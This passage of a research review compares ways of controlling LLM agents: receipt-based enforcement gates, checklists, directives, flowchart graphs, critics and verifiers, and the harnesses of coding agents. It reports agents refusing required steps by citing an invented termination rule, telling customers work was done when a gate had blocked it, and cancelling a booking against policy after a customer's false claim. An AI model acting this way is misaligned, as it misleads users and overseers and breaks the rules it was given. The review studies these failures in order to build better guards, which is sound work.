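| Checklist | 55 | 59 | 80 | 88 | 32 | 36 |
| Directives | 84 | 87 | 88 | 95 | 68 | 75 |
| Enforcement | 98 | 98 | 95 | 93 | 98 | 97 |

Without reasoning, directives clearly beat the checklist, and enforcement clearly beat directives. The checklist was significantly better than the bare transcript only for the larger model on ten steps. In a second set of projects, about releasing software, the larger model scored 48% with the bare transcript, 44% with the checklist, 78% with directives and 93% with enforcement, so the checklist again made no clear difference.

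Reasoning raised the larger model's score with the transcript on ten steps from 38% to 80%. That left little room for enforcement to improve results, and its lead over directives was no longer significant.

The high scores under enforcement are little evidence of the agent's ability. Zhang and colleagues put a program with no memory behind the same gate and had it attempt every step the user mentioned. It succeeded in 99% of runs because the gate blocked every step that should not happen. Enforcement therefore mainly tests whether the record is correct.

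Clearer instructions also helped a great deal. The first version didn't say that each step should happen only once, and the larger model, with reasoning and using the transcript, succeeded in 29% of ten-step runs. After Zhang and colleagues added a sentence stating the rule and rearranged some requests, it succeeded in 80%. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, they only added the sentence, and successes with reasoning rose from 16 to 32 out of 32 runs. If an agent runs on a strong reasoning model, adding the sentence is worth trying before building a gate.

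### Repeating a step the checklist marks as done

In one ten-step run, the agent obtained an insurance certificate at turn 15 and received a receipt. At turn 20, the user asked it to sort out the insurance, giving a new work-order number but not asking it to redo anything. With the checklist, the agent replied that the step was "already marked DONE in the checklist, but we proceed", and booked it again. With directives, it confirmed the earlier work and booked nothing. It did the same under enforcement, so the gate had nothing to refuse.

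To find out why agents do this, Zhang and colleagues replayed 248 such moments from the larger model's transcript runs, each with a single change. The system prompt contains the standing instructions given at the start of the conversation.

| Change | Finished step repeated (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Checklist added to the user's message | 10 |
| Checklist added to the system prompt | 21 |
| Directive added to the user's message | 1 |
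| Directive added to the system prompt | 9 |
| Agent's earlier receipt rewritten as ordinary prose | 36 |
| Agent's earlier reply deleted | 79 |

In most repeats, the agent's reply never mentioned that the step had already been done. The agent checked the prerequisites, found them complete and went ahead. It had worked out that the step could run, but not whether the user still needed it. A refund agent that reasons this way would find the customer verified and the supervisor's approval on file, then refund the $140 a second time.

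The smaller model often wrote that the step was already done and then added the booking line anyway, apparently as a citation. Zhang and colleagues rescored the runs without counting booking lines inside refusals. The larger model's ten-step scores became 50% for the transcript, 79% for the checklist, 90% for directives and 98% for enforcement. The checklist's score rose the most, and the gap between directives and enforcement was no longer significant for this model.

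A version with real tool calls avoids the ambiguity. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the ten-step test in LangGraph and ran each set-up 50 times. The larger model scored 34%, 62%, 96% and 98%, and the smaller one 52%, 58%, 88% and 88%. Another LangGraph comparison, covered in the next section, had the opposite result. With tools, the checklist cut the larger model's repeated steps from 39 to 2. Most of its remaining errors were steps taken too early or without a request. Since a refund agent pays through a tool, an accurate checklist would probably prevent more double payments than the text version of the test suggests. The enforcement gate never refused a call from the larger model in this test, so it added nothing to the effect of the directives.

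The smaller model made a different error. When the user asked for a blocked step, it completed the prerequisites and then the step itself. This counted as an error because the instructions told the agent to act only on request, though a shop might want an agent asked for a $140 refund to get the approval first. The gate allowed all of these calls because each was permitted when the agent made it. A stricter gate that allowed only the step the matcher had picked raised success from 88% to 96%.

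### A ledger the agent writes itself

Zhang and colleagues also had the larger model keep its own list of statuses. The controller showed the model this list on every turn but never checked it. Without reasoning, the model succeeded in 70% of ten-step runs and 79% of fifteen-step runs using its own list, compared with 55% and 59% using the always-correct checklist.

They suggest that writing a status influences a model's behaviour more than reading one. But the advantage almost disappears when booking lines inside refusals aren't counted. The model's own ledger then scores 81% and the checklist 79% on ten steps, and 80% and 77% on fifteen. Writing "done" also didn't reliably stop the model from repeating a step. In 44 of the 46 repeats examined across the two project sizes, its own ledger already marked the step as done.

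The wording of a record seems to matter too. When a memory system added the five most similar past exchanges to the transcript word for word, the larger model's success rose to 67% on ten steps and 71% on fifteen. With Mem0, a memory product that stores facts as model-written summaries, success was 43% and 45%, about the same as with the transcript alone. Mem0's summaries often named the finished step and its receipt number, but the agent repeated the step anyway. Compaction may carry the same risk, because it also replaces the original receipts with shorter accounts.

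When either memory system replaced the transcript, the agent succeeded in at most 2 of 128 runs. A search for messages similar to the current one doesn't reliably find everything the agent still has to do.

### Obedience, omissions and silent refusals

In fifteen-step runs under the original instructions, the larger model obeyed 94.8% of directives not to act, the smaller one 85.4%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro all of them. Each run contains five or six such directives, so the larger model still disobeyed at least once in 17% of runs.

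When Zhang and colleagues moved the directives from the user's message to the system prompt, the larger model's ten-step success without enforcement fell from 84% to 39%. With enforcement, it fell from 98% to 66%, and the smaller model's fifteen-step success fell from 97% to 26%. The gate still blocked forbidden steps, but the runs failed because the agents skipped required ones. A gate can't force an agent to act, so enforcement needs no obedience, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, only when preventing forbidden steps. The experiment didn't test refusals without directives, which would have shown how much of the enforcement score comes from the gate itself.

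In the larger model's enforcement runs under the original instructions, the agent left out 68 required steps. In 35 cases the record wrongly listed the step as blocked. The agent declined another 17 steps that the directive told it to do, nine times citing an invented rule that the project had been terminated, and wrote the wrong code for the other 16. A simple check of the record for missing codes, cancelled prerequisites and circular dependencies flagged every run in which a wrongly blocked step caused an omission. A builder can run that check without knowing the right answers.

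Refusals can also mislead the user. The gate reported a refusal only on the next turn, after the agent's reply had gone out. With the smaller model, the replies for 70 of 86 refused bookings read as if the work had been completed. In the refund task, the customer would read that another $140 was on its way, although the gate had blocked the payment. When the gate returned the refusal within the same turn, before the agent wrote its reply, none of the replies in 89 refused turns read that way, and the success rate didn't change.

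In this test, the gates used between 88% and 100% as many tokens as the transcript set-up, even with a generous allowance for the matcher. Agents replied more briefly to directives, which kept later prompts short. The checklist used 34% to 58% more tokens than the transcript set-up because each new copy stayed in the conversation.

### Wrong records and reworded requests

To see how enforcement depends on its record, Zhang and colleagues inserted random errors into it during fifteen-step runs with the larger model.

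| Average errors inserted per run | Successful runs (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 98 |
| 0.8 | 72 |
| 1.9 | 41 |
| 6.5 | 6 |

Wrongly marking a step as done did the most harm. It ruined all 12 runs in which it was the only error, while losing a prerequisite ruined none of 16. The gate usually had no action to block, because the agent followed the false directive and skipped the step. For example, if a ledger wrongly listed a $45 kettle refund as paid, the agent would tell the customer that the money had been sent, and the customer would get nothing.

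Most of these errors can be repaired if the controller keeps its receipts in a separate log. In an analysis of the recorded runs, using that log to recalculate which steps were done corrected at least 97% of the decisions the errors had changed. The rest had been changed by lost prerequisites, which receipts can't restore.

In a more realistic test of the matcher, Zhang and colleagues had another model reword the user's requests and repeated 64 of the larger model's fifteen-step runs. Success fell from 92% to 58% with directives and from 100% to 78% with enforcement. The transcript and checklist set-ups, which use no matcher, showed no significant change. The matcher still chose the right step about 97.6% of the time, but it has to match 19 requests in each run, and one mistake is enough to fail the run.

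Nearly all the mistakes came from one phrase, "the major equipment acquisition", a paraphrase of the request to place the main equipment order. The matcher mistook it for a neighbouring step about equipment. The controller then reported that the work was done or blocked, and the agent accepted this. The agent interpreted the same phrase correctly when it appeared in a plain transcript. The size of the drop depends heavily on one unlucky paraphrase, but similar mistakes are likely in any shop whose orders contain similar items.

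In a further test, the user named two available steps without saying which one to do, so the agent should have asked. The matcher correctly picked neither, so the controller issued no directive, and the gate let the agent carry out one of the steps in 32 of 111 cases. Zhang and colleagues recommend that a controller show the user which step it has matched, and ask when it can't match one.

### Airline bookings

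These projects came from the researchers' own generator, so they also tested the gate on two outside benchmarks. The first was τ²-bench, the customer service simulation used in the *LEANGUARD* tests. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes an airline part with 50 tasks, in which the agent can read and change a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The score depends on the final database contents and on whether the agent gave the customer the necessary information. The booking tools don't enforce all of the airline's written policy, so an agent can cancel a ticket in violation of it.

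Zhang and colleagues had the larger model turn the policy into 16 rules. They then compared four ways of using the rules, with two attempts at each task. A "wrong change" is a change that doesn't appear in the task's reference solution.

| Set-up | Attempts that succeeded (%) | Attempts with a wrong change (%) | Rule-breaking changes carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 39 | 54 | 26 |
| Relevant facts and rules shown | 52 | 38 | 4 |
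| Refusal that the agent can override by repeating the call | 49 | 44 | 8 |
| Enforcement | 54 | 35 | 0 |

Enforcement raised success by 15 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 4 to 26. Showing the facts did almost as well, and the experiment was too small to tell whether the three guarded versions differed in success. They differed more in the violations they let through. In one attempt with the version that let the agent override a refusal, the simulated customer claimed that a colleague had promised a cancellation. The agent acknowledged that the booking didn't qualify but cancelled it "as a goodwill gesture".

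The smaller model scored 73.0% without the gate and 75.5% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Without the gate, only 3.5% of its attempts broke a rule the gate could check, compared with 24% for the larger model. Its mistakes were more often wrong details, such as the wrong flight in a change the policy allowed. Model size doesn't explain the difference in rule-breaking in general, since the rate was 3% for an even smaller Qwen model and 24% for GPT-4.1 mini.

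*LEANGUARD*'s airline results fit this pattern, since its agents rarely made forbidden calls and its guard brought no clear gain. *Reason Less, Verify More* reports a gain from four hand-written guards on the same airline tasks. GPT-4o mini improved from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with three times as many attempts showed almost the same improvement. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but this test was not repeated. The improvement was concentrated in tasks where a guard refused something. The guard on cancellations accounted for nearly all of it, while only 5% of another guard's refusals were correct. The guards added little in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforce their own rules.

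Rules that a model drafts from a policy need testing before use. The final set blocked none of the 49 correct changes in the reference solutions, after Zhang and colleagues had revised two rules by comparing them with such solutions. A new, unrevised draft from the same policy blocked 10 of the 49.

*Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that τ³-bench, the benchmark's successor, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks. This makes scores from different versions hard to compare. Two of the revised tasks rest on the same policy clause but expect opposite answers, one allowing a workaround and the other refusing it. When a clause is this ambiguous, someone writing a guard has no single rule to encode.

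### A simulated week

The second outside test measures whether an agent remembers to do things at the right time. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) runs an agent through a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent chooses an everyday activity and selects any postponed tasks that are now due, such as taking an antibiotic at breakfast or finishing a form when an appointment site posts it. The agent sees the clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information only when it checks them.

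Let $TP$ be the number of due tasks the agent selects on time, $FP$ the selections that weren't due, and $FN$ the due tasks it didn't select. The score is

$$\text{Set-F1} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

so an agent can't do well by selecting everything or by doing nothing. Liu and Gabriel found that a to-do list written by the agent raised the average across eight models from 60.0% to 62.8%, though it hurt two of the stronger ones.

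Zhang and colleagues ran the same week four times with each of the set-ups below. The agent's model compiled the record here, so the checklist could contain mistakes.

| Set-up | Qwen3-235B, Set-F1 (%) | Qwen3.6-35B, Set-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 67 | 63 |
| Agent's own list | 71 | 66 |
| Checklist | 77 | 72 |
| Directives | 71 | 72 |
| Enforcing the matcher's view of what is due | 70 | 55 |
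| Refusing only finished or cancelled tasks | 72 | 66 |

The checklist did best for the larger model and tied with directives for the smaller one. It listed the condition each task was waiting for, and the larger model's false alarms dropped from about eight per run to one. But it didn't get the agent to look for hidden information, and the larger model still missed all 15 tasks that depended on sources other than the clock.

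Enforcement could prevent few errors, because finished tasks disappear from the menu and can't be repeated. The matcher still had to judge from a description of the scene whether a task was due now. With the smaller model, it recognised only 37% of due tasks. The gate refused about 22 selections per run, and about 17 of those were tasks that were due, so the agent did worse than with no help.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that enforcement raises average success when failures are frequent and state-decidable, meaning they can be detected from the task state. It changes nothing when such failures are rare, and it hurts when the gate relies on a judgement that is often wrong. A double refund can be detected from the state, but deciding whether a customer's message asks for a new payment takes judgement. A shop can measure how often state-decidable failures occur by logging what a gate would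 refuse before switching it on. If a mistake is expensive enough, the shop may want to block it even when it is too rare to affect the average.

### Limits of the experiment

The main test had one scripted, cooperative user. Its two domains, procurement and software releases, used the same project structure with different vocabulary. Most of the evidence comes from two open models, and DeepSeek V4 Pro had only 32 runs per set-up. The traps were probably more frequent than in ordinary work, so the failure rates aren't forecasts for a real workplace.

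The script also labelled the small-talk turns for the controller, so the matcher never had to recognise a message that contained no request. The projects had no deadlines, budgets or conflicting duties. In the LangGraph version the tools never failed, so the experiment didn't test what happens when a payment service charges the customer and then times out.

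## Experiments in which added control did not help

Zhang and colleagues tested gates that refused specific actions based on receipts, and these mostly worked. Other kinds of added control did worse in two experiments from 2026. Agents' performance did not improve, or got worse, when a graph chose their next instruction or a second model call reviewed their actions.

### A procedure in the prompt, or one node at a time

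In *In-Context Prompting Obsoletes Agent Orchestration for Procedural Tasks*, Dennis, Diamond and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same customer-service procedures in two ways. Each procedure was a flowchart whose nodes were agent or customer turns, with decision hubs where the path split.

In the prompt version, the model received the whole flowchart as text and had to track its own position. In the graph version, LangGraph tracked the position and gave the model only the current node's instructions. At each hub, an extra model call read the conversation and picked a branch. For instance, the branches at the first hub in travel booking were asking for missing details, clarifying unclear ones, presenting options and closing the conversation.

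The travel booking and Zoom support procedures had 14 nodes each, and the insurance claims procedure had 55. Another Claude model played the customer in 200 conversations for each version in each domain. A Claude judge scored each conversation from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including consistency, naturalness and whether the agent followed the procedure to an end point. A score of 3 or less on that last criterion counted as a failure.

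| | Travel | Zoom | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures, prompt (%) | 11.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| Failures, graph (%) | 24.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 |
| Model calls per conversation, prompt | 8.7 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Model calls per conversation, graph | 10.8 | 9.4 | 17.3 |
| Tokens per conversation, prompt | 27,687 | 21,429 | 68,132 |
| Tokens per conversation, graph | 17,645 | 12,517 | 42,876 |
| Cost per conversation, prompt ($) | 0.103 | 0.076 | 0.223 |
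| Cost per conversation, graph ($) | 0.077 | 0.054 | 0.174 |

The graph version was cheaper despite its extra calls, because the prompt version sent the entire flowchart again on every turn.

The prompt version scored higher on every criterion in every domain, across 15 comparisons. Because a Claude judge might be biased towards text that Claude wrote freely, Dennis and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rescore all 1,200 conversations. With GPT-4.1's scores, 11 of the 15 comparisons significantly favoured the prompt and none favoured the graph. The difference in naturalness almost disappeared, so bias in the Claude judge probably accounted for most of it.

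Dennis and colleagues blame routing for many of the failures. In travel booking, the graph version sometimes jumped to an ending before the customer had what they needed, or went back and forth between assessing the request and gathering information. In insurance, a claim misclassified at the start led to the wrong questions and then the wrong coverage decision.

Their published examples support this explanation less well than the failure rates do. In the Zoom example, both versions told the customer to check the Mac's microphone permission. In the prompt version, the simulated customer found it switched off, and turning it on fixed the problem. In the graph version, the customer replied that Chrome already had permission, so the agent faced a harder problem. In the travel example, they fault the graph version for losing the fact that a €2,600 budget was per person, but the customer had just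 called it the total for four people. Chance differences in what the simulated customer says should largely cancel out over 200 conversations.

The experiment also changed two things at once. The graph hid the rest of the procedure from the model, and a separate call chose the branch. No version showed the model the whole procedure while still routing from outside, so either change could be responsible for the result. The agents also had no tools, so they couldn't pay, book or refund anything. Dennis and colleagues accept that orchestration may still help when agents use tools or external state, or run on smaller models.

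### A critic and a memory added to ReAct

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) used 50 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and placing hospital patients. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The agent read the rules in plain English, while a hidden formal model determined whether each action was allowed in the current state. For example, the agent could assign traffic to a server only if the server's load was below its capacity. The agent could always look up the state, which used one step of its budget. A disallowed action ended the run at once because it represented an action that would be unsafe in real use.

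One experiment compared ReAct with two extensions. In the first, a separate call to the same model reviewed each proposed action and could reject it with a reason. The second was a version of Reflexion limited to a single run, on the grounds that a deployed agent can't retry after an unsafe action. The model wrote a short lesson whenever it made a badly formed call, such as one with the wrong number of arguments. The original Reflexion learned from whole failed attempts, so this test provides little evidence about how well that method works.

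The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each agent solved.

| | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 |
| ReAct with lessons | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 |
| ReAct with a critic | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 |

Neither extension beat ReAct with any model. But each agent attempted each task once, and a difference had to reach 22.5 points to be statistically significant, so the test would have missed a modest benefit. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues chose old models that don't reason at length before answering because the designs under test were made for such models.

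With all three designs, about two-thirds of runs on solvable tasks ended in a disallowed action. Agents checked the state before only 7.3% of their actions, although their instructions advised them to check when unsure. The critic couldn't make up for this, because it read the same history as the agent and had no way to look up the state. In the refund task, such a critic would reread the conversation to decide whether the $140 had gone out, without querying the payment service. The critic's rejections also used up steps, and 15.0% of runs with the critic on solvable tasks exhausted the budget, compared with 0.6% for ReAct.

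The best agent solved 40.0% of the tasks, while the same model, GPT-4o, solved 77.5% when it reasoned first and then wrote out a complete plan. The agent could have fetched the rules, made that plan and carried it out within its budget, so the tasks were no harder for it. It did worse because it committed to actions one at a time, before it had a plan.

This result is compatible with using gates, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend one, a reliable validator that blocks disallowed actions before they run. It would turn every fatal error in their test into a refusal, but they leave open whether agents would then recover. Agents in the *LEANGUARD* tests rarely recovered from refusals.

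### Choosing the words and permitting the payment

The graph, the critic and the gate all add control to an agent, but they control different things.

| | Graph | Critic | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it decides | Which instructions the model sees | Whether a proposed action seems right | Whether an action may run |
| Who judges the state | A model reading the conversation | A model reading the history | Code reading receipts, after a model has matched the request to a step |
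| What counts as success | A model's rating of the conversation | Reaching the goal without a disallowed action | Doing every required step exactly once and nothing else |
| Models tested | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | Qwen3, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro |

In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the agent behind the gate still had the whole project plan and the full conversation in its prompt. The prompt version that won the customer-service test by Dennis and colleagues used the same arrangement, so the two designs can be combined. A shop can give the model the whole refund procedure and put a gate on the payment tool.

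The scoring methods also miss different failures. A judge who reads only the conversation could give full marks to an agent that refunds the headphones twice, while an agent that made the customer repeat every detail would still pass under exact scoring.

*Graph-Based Agentic AI with LangGraph* (2026) recommends LangGraph for products that need lasting state, points for human review and routing that an auditor can follow, but says that simpler approaches are often better for linear tasks. Dennis and colleagues measured none of these properties, so a graph could do worse on their criteria and still be the better choice for a refund that has to wait three days for a supervisor's approval.

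### Right answers without the required checks

Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, made a similar comparison with tools. The tasks came from SOP-Bench, a set of business procedures such as classifying dangerous goods or checking a company's identity. The model either had the whole procedure in its prompt or received one step at a time from a server. The server released the next step when the model reported that it had finished the last one, without requiring a receipt.

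Across 15,475 trials, the researchers counted correct answers and checked the tool logs. They classified a run as following the procedure if the agent called at least half of the expected tools.

| Model | Change in correct answers (points) | Change in correct answers that followed the procedure (points) | Runs that followed the procedure, whole prompt (%) | Same, one step at a time (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
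| Ministral 3 8B | +2.3 | +6.5 | 76 | 95 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −2.5 | +0.4 | 86 | 97 |
| GLM 5 | −4.7 | −2.9 | 92 | 99 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −3.8 | −1.7 | 95 | 99 |

The three stronger models' answers were slightly more accurate when the prompt contained the whole procedure, which agrees with Dennis and colleagues. But on the task of checking a company's identity, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers with that prompt came from runs that hadn't followed the procedure. A bank that must carry out those checks by law can't use such answers.

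The improvement for the stronger models depends on the lenient threshold. When Schabert and Peters counted a run as compliant only if it used every expected tool, step-by-step delivery lowered the share of compliant runs from 87% to 84% for GLM 5 and from 89% to 83% for Kimi K2.5. It also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much.

The losses occurred mainly in procedures with many branches. Averaged over the four models, correct answers that followed the procedure fell by 21.6 points on video classification and by 14.0 on one version of a task about detecting referral abuse. The model couldn't look ahead to later steps, and the server didn't use results to choose a branch.

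### Graphs that beat the single prompt

*STAGE* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study from a bank, provides the strongest evidence against the conclusion of Dennis and colleagues. It compares a single agent that has the complete policy with a graph of smaller tasks, using the same model for both. Each node in the graph sees only the relevant part of the policy and returns its findings in a fixed format. Shared memory carries facts between nodes, and code moves the run along the permitted paths. The graph did better in all 18 comparisons across five workflows. On the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in all three runs on 32.5% of cases as a single agent and 92.5% with the graph.

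They also changed one feature of the graph at a time, which Dennis and colleagues had not done. The table again gives the percentage of cases in which all three runs succeeded. "Disputes" is one of the bank's own workflows.

| Workflow and model | Full system | Model picks the next node | Every node sees the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.5 | 45.0 | 70.0 |
| Telecom, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.5 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
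| Disputes, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0 | 84.0 | 64.0 |
| Disputes, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |

This conflicts with the finding by Dennis and colleagues that a model does better when it sees everything. The choice of models may explain part of the conflict. Luo and colleagues tested only economical models and suggest that a complete policy may be more than such models can handle at once. The tasks also differ, because the agents at the bank had to use tools and reach a correct outcome, and they got no credit for a pleasant conversation. Their routing test was also harder than a decision hub, since the model could jump to any node in the graph. These are the designers' own results, and outsiders can't repeat the bank experiments because the bank's policies and cases are private.

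The referral abuse task appears in both studies of business procedures. The graph raised single-run success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, depending on the model, while step-by-step delivery lowered scores. The handling of branches is a likely reason for the difference, though the studies also used different models and possibly different versions of the task. Code in the graph follows the branch that matches a node's declared result, whereas the step server left the model to handle branches without seeing the next steps.

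*PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested whether a flowchart works better inside the agent's prompt or outside it. Before each reply, a separate model call, the *verifier*, reads the conversation, records each request's progress and gives the agent the next step. It accepts facts about eligibility only if a tool result confirms them. With GPT-5.4 as both agent and verifier, the percentages of tasks solved in all four attempts were as follows.

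| | ReAct | Flowchart in the agent's prompt | Verifier without a flowchart | Verifier with the flowchart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50 tasks) | 46.0 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 62.0 |
| Retail (40 tasks) | 57.5 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 72.5 |
| Telecom (40 tasks) | 25.0 | 32.5 | 35.0 | 67.5 |

The ReAct agent already had the airline's or shop's policy as ordinary text. Adding the flowchart to its prompt barely helped on airline tasks and hurt on retail ones. The verifier's lead on retail tasks could also be chance, since on the full set of 114 it scored 61.4% and ReAct scored 59.6%. On telecom support tasks, which involve long sequences of diagnosing, instructing and checking, the gain was large on the full set too, from 19.3% to 61.4%.

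The gain was smaller for a stronger agent. On airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 72% to 78% with the verifier, but it also reached 78% with a simpler guard that checked only proposed changes to the database. The verifier added about $0.40 to each conversation, which is more than an entire insurance conversation cost in either version that Dennis and colleagues tested.

### Misrouting in graphs and gates

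Misclassifying a message does similar damage in graphs and gates. If a graph sends the remark about the $140 to the node for new refunds, the agent starts asking which item the customer wants to return. If a gate's matcher makes the same mistake, the agent gets a false directive. The model might have understood the remark correctly from the conversation, but the controller has already classified it.

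Small error rates add up over a conversation. In the insurance test, the graph version made 17.3 calls over 26.4 turns, about half of which were the agent's, so roughly four calls per conversation went on routing. Dennis and colleagues don't report how often those calls were right. If each was right 97% of the time and the errors were independent, then

$$1 - 0.97^4 \approx 0.11$$

so about 11% of conversations would contain a wrong turn. The actual gap in failure rates was 12 points. Rare matcher errors added up in the same way when Zhang and colleagues reworded the requests.

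Checking the facts with receipts or tool results doesn't remove this problem. Kang and colleagues examined 18 failed runs that used their verifier and traced 10 to the verifier handing the customer to a human too early.

### Stronger models and their habits

Added control may fail to help because good models no longer need it. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) hypothesizes that developers now train models inside coding loops, where the models learn to plan, recover from errors and decide when to stop, which the software around them used to handle. *Beyond the Model* (2026) provides some support from programming tasks, where OpenCode, a full-featured harness, beat a minimal one by about 6 points with Qwen3-Max and by 2.67 points with the newer Qwen3.7-Max. The advantage didn't shrink steadily with other models, and the paper suggests that very weak models can't make good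 use of a complex harness.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that stronger models would depend less on the design around them, but found otherwise. The study compared ReAct with two designs that plan first, one of which also has a model rate progress. With Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions, the best and worst designs differed by 28 points after Starace excluded runs affected by a software defect, and by 14 points with those runs counted as failures. For GPT-5.5 the gap was 6 points. The ReAct agents had a web browser while the others had a search tool, which may explain part of the difference.

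The newest comparison, *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an agent's habits matter more than its general ability. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required searching files, databases and the web. It compared a single ReAct-style agent with a team in which a planner divides the work, specialists do it, and a verifier accepts each result or sends it back.

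Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra already investigated carefully on their own. Working in the team lowered their accuracy by 5 points on average and raised the cost by 70%. The verifier approved 87% of their wrong answers. It could also be too strict. Working alone, Astra needed four calls to determine whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. In the team, the verifier rejected a table because its heading was "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the agent reported that the question could not be answered.

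GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 often answered without looking at the data, and the team raised their accuracy by 23 points at four times the cost. Forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the team, closed at most 37% of the gap, because the agent tended to take one action and then repeat its original answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash started at about the same accuracy as GPT-5.5 but already looked at the data, and the team raised its accuracy by less than a point. The enforcement gate on airline bookings likewise helped only the Qwen model that often broke the rules.

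## What the source code of deployed agents shows

Source code shows which designs developers chose for software that people use, whereas researchers chose the designs in the experiments so far. Two studies from 2026 examined the source code of well-known coding agents. Most of these agents run a ReAct-style loop, to which their developers have added repairs, retries and permission checks.

### Thirteen coding agents

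For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the code of 13 open-source coding agents, each at a fixed version so that others can check the findings. The table sorts the agents by their main control structure.

| Main structure | Agents |
|---|---|
| Fixed series of scripts | Agentless |
| Loop that the user drives | Aider |
| Sequential ReAct loop | SWE-agent, mini-swe-agent, OpenHands, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Cline, OpenCode |
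| Stages with different tools | AutoCodeRover, Prometheus |
| Search through a tree of possible actions | DARS-Agent, Moatless Tools |

Eleven of the 13 agents combine several kinds of loop. AutoCodeRover, for example, finds the faulty code in one stage and writes the patch in another, and in the first stage the model can call search tools for up to 15 rounds. In Moatless Tools, a setting determines whether the same agent works through one sequence of actions or explores a tree of alternatives. The two exceptions are Agentless and mini-swe-agent, which their developers deliberately kept minimal.

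Most of these agents run on a while loop. Rombaut counts eight such agents in the text, but the accompanying table lists only seven. That list differs slightly from the ReAct group. Aider has a while loop but doesn't follow the ReAct pattern, because the user picks the files and the model has no tools to call. Cline follows the ReAct pattern but uses a function that calls itself after each step instead of a while loop.

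### Repairs and retries

Many of these agents also use *generate-test-repair*, which Rombaut traces to Reflexion. After Aider's model edits a file, the controller checks the code for errors, runs the tests and sends any failures back to the model. By default it does this up to three times. Reflexion also has the model try again after a failure, but the model starts over with a written lesson. Aider's model instead gets the raw error messages and continues from the files it has already edited.

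SWE-agent can use *multi-attempt retry*, in which it makes several complete attempts at a task, sometimes with different models, and a reviewer model picks the best one. Each attempt starts fresh, as in Reflexion, but uses no information from the others.

Both methods suit code, because the controller can test a patch before anyone relies on it and discard it if it fails.

### Prometheus

Prometheus, which repairs reported software bugs, is the only one of the 13 agents whose control flow is a compiled state graph, built with LangGraph. Within a node, the model works in a ReAct loop. Code selects the next node based on recorded fields, such as whether the agent has reproduced the bug.

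Each node also has its own tools. The node that edits files has five file tools, the one that writes a test to reproduce the bug can only read files, and the one that verifies the fix can only run commands. The model therefore has no file-editing tool while it verifies a fix. None of the other agents ties tools to individual nodes, although AutoCodeRover gets a similar effect by giving its search stage only search tools.

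Because the graph is a data structure, a developer can inspect its permitted paths before a run, and LangGraph can save the current position and resume from it. The graphs are nested at least four levels deep. Step limits guarantee that cycles end. When the graph returns to an earlier node for a retry, the controller can clear that node's messages, which keeps the prompt short but removes the record of what the model tried before.

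### Agents built by model providers

Rombaut left out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because its source wasn't public. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) included it by using a copy of the source that circulated in March 2026. The paper studied eleven systems, including the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Six of the eleven are also in Rombaut's sample, so the two studies together cover 18 different agents.

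Nine of the eleven run the basic cycle of acting and observing. Aider adds its repair step, and OpenClaw, a messaging assistant that passes coding work to other agents, responds to events. None of the eleven uses LangGraph or another general agent framework to run its agent. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that developers prefer code they can debug directly when an agent changes real software, but they didn't interview the developers.

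Smaller state machines do appear inside these loops. Gemini CLI, Google's agent, moves every tool call from "validating" to "executing" and then to "completed" or "errored". All four provider-built agents also have a read-only planning mode. In Gemini CLI's version, the agent can use only reading tools until the user approves its plan. This amounts to a machine with two states, planning and working, with the user's approval as the guard between them. Once the agent is working, the model again chooses its own next step.

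### Advice and enforcement in the same product

Current coding agents combine text that the model may ignore with rules that code enforces. Five of their common features differ in how much they leave to the model.

| Feature | What code controls | What depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| To-do list | Storing the list | Following it and ticking items truthfully |
| Skills | Which skills the model can see | Opening the right one and following it |
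| Hooks | Blocking or changing a tool call | Acting on any text the hook adds |
| Permission checks | Refusing a call or asking a person | What to try after a refusal |
| Saved sessions | Storing and restoring the history | Working out from it what is left to do |

*To-do lists* are advisory in Claude Code and Codex. Both have a tool for writing one, but a run normally ends when the model stops requesting tools, even if some items are unticked.

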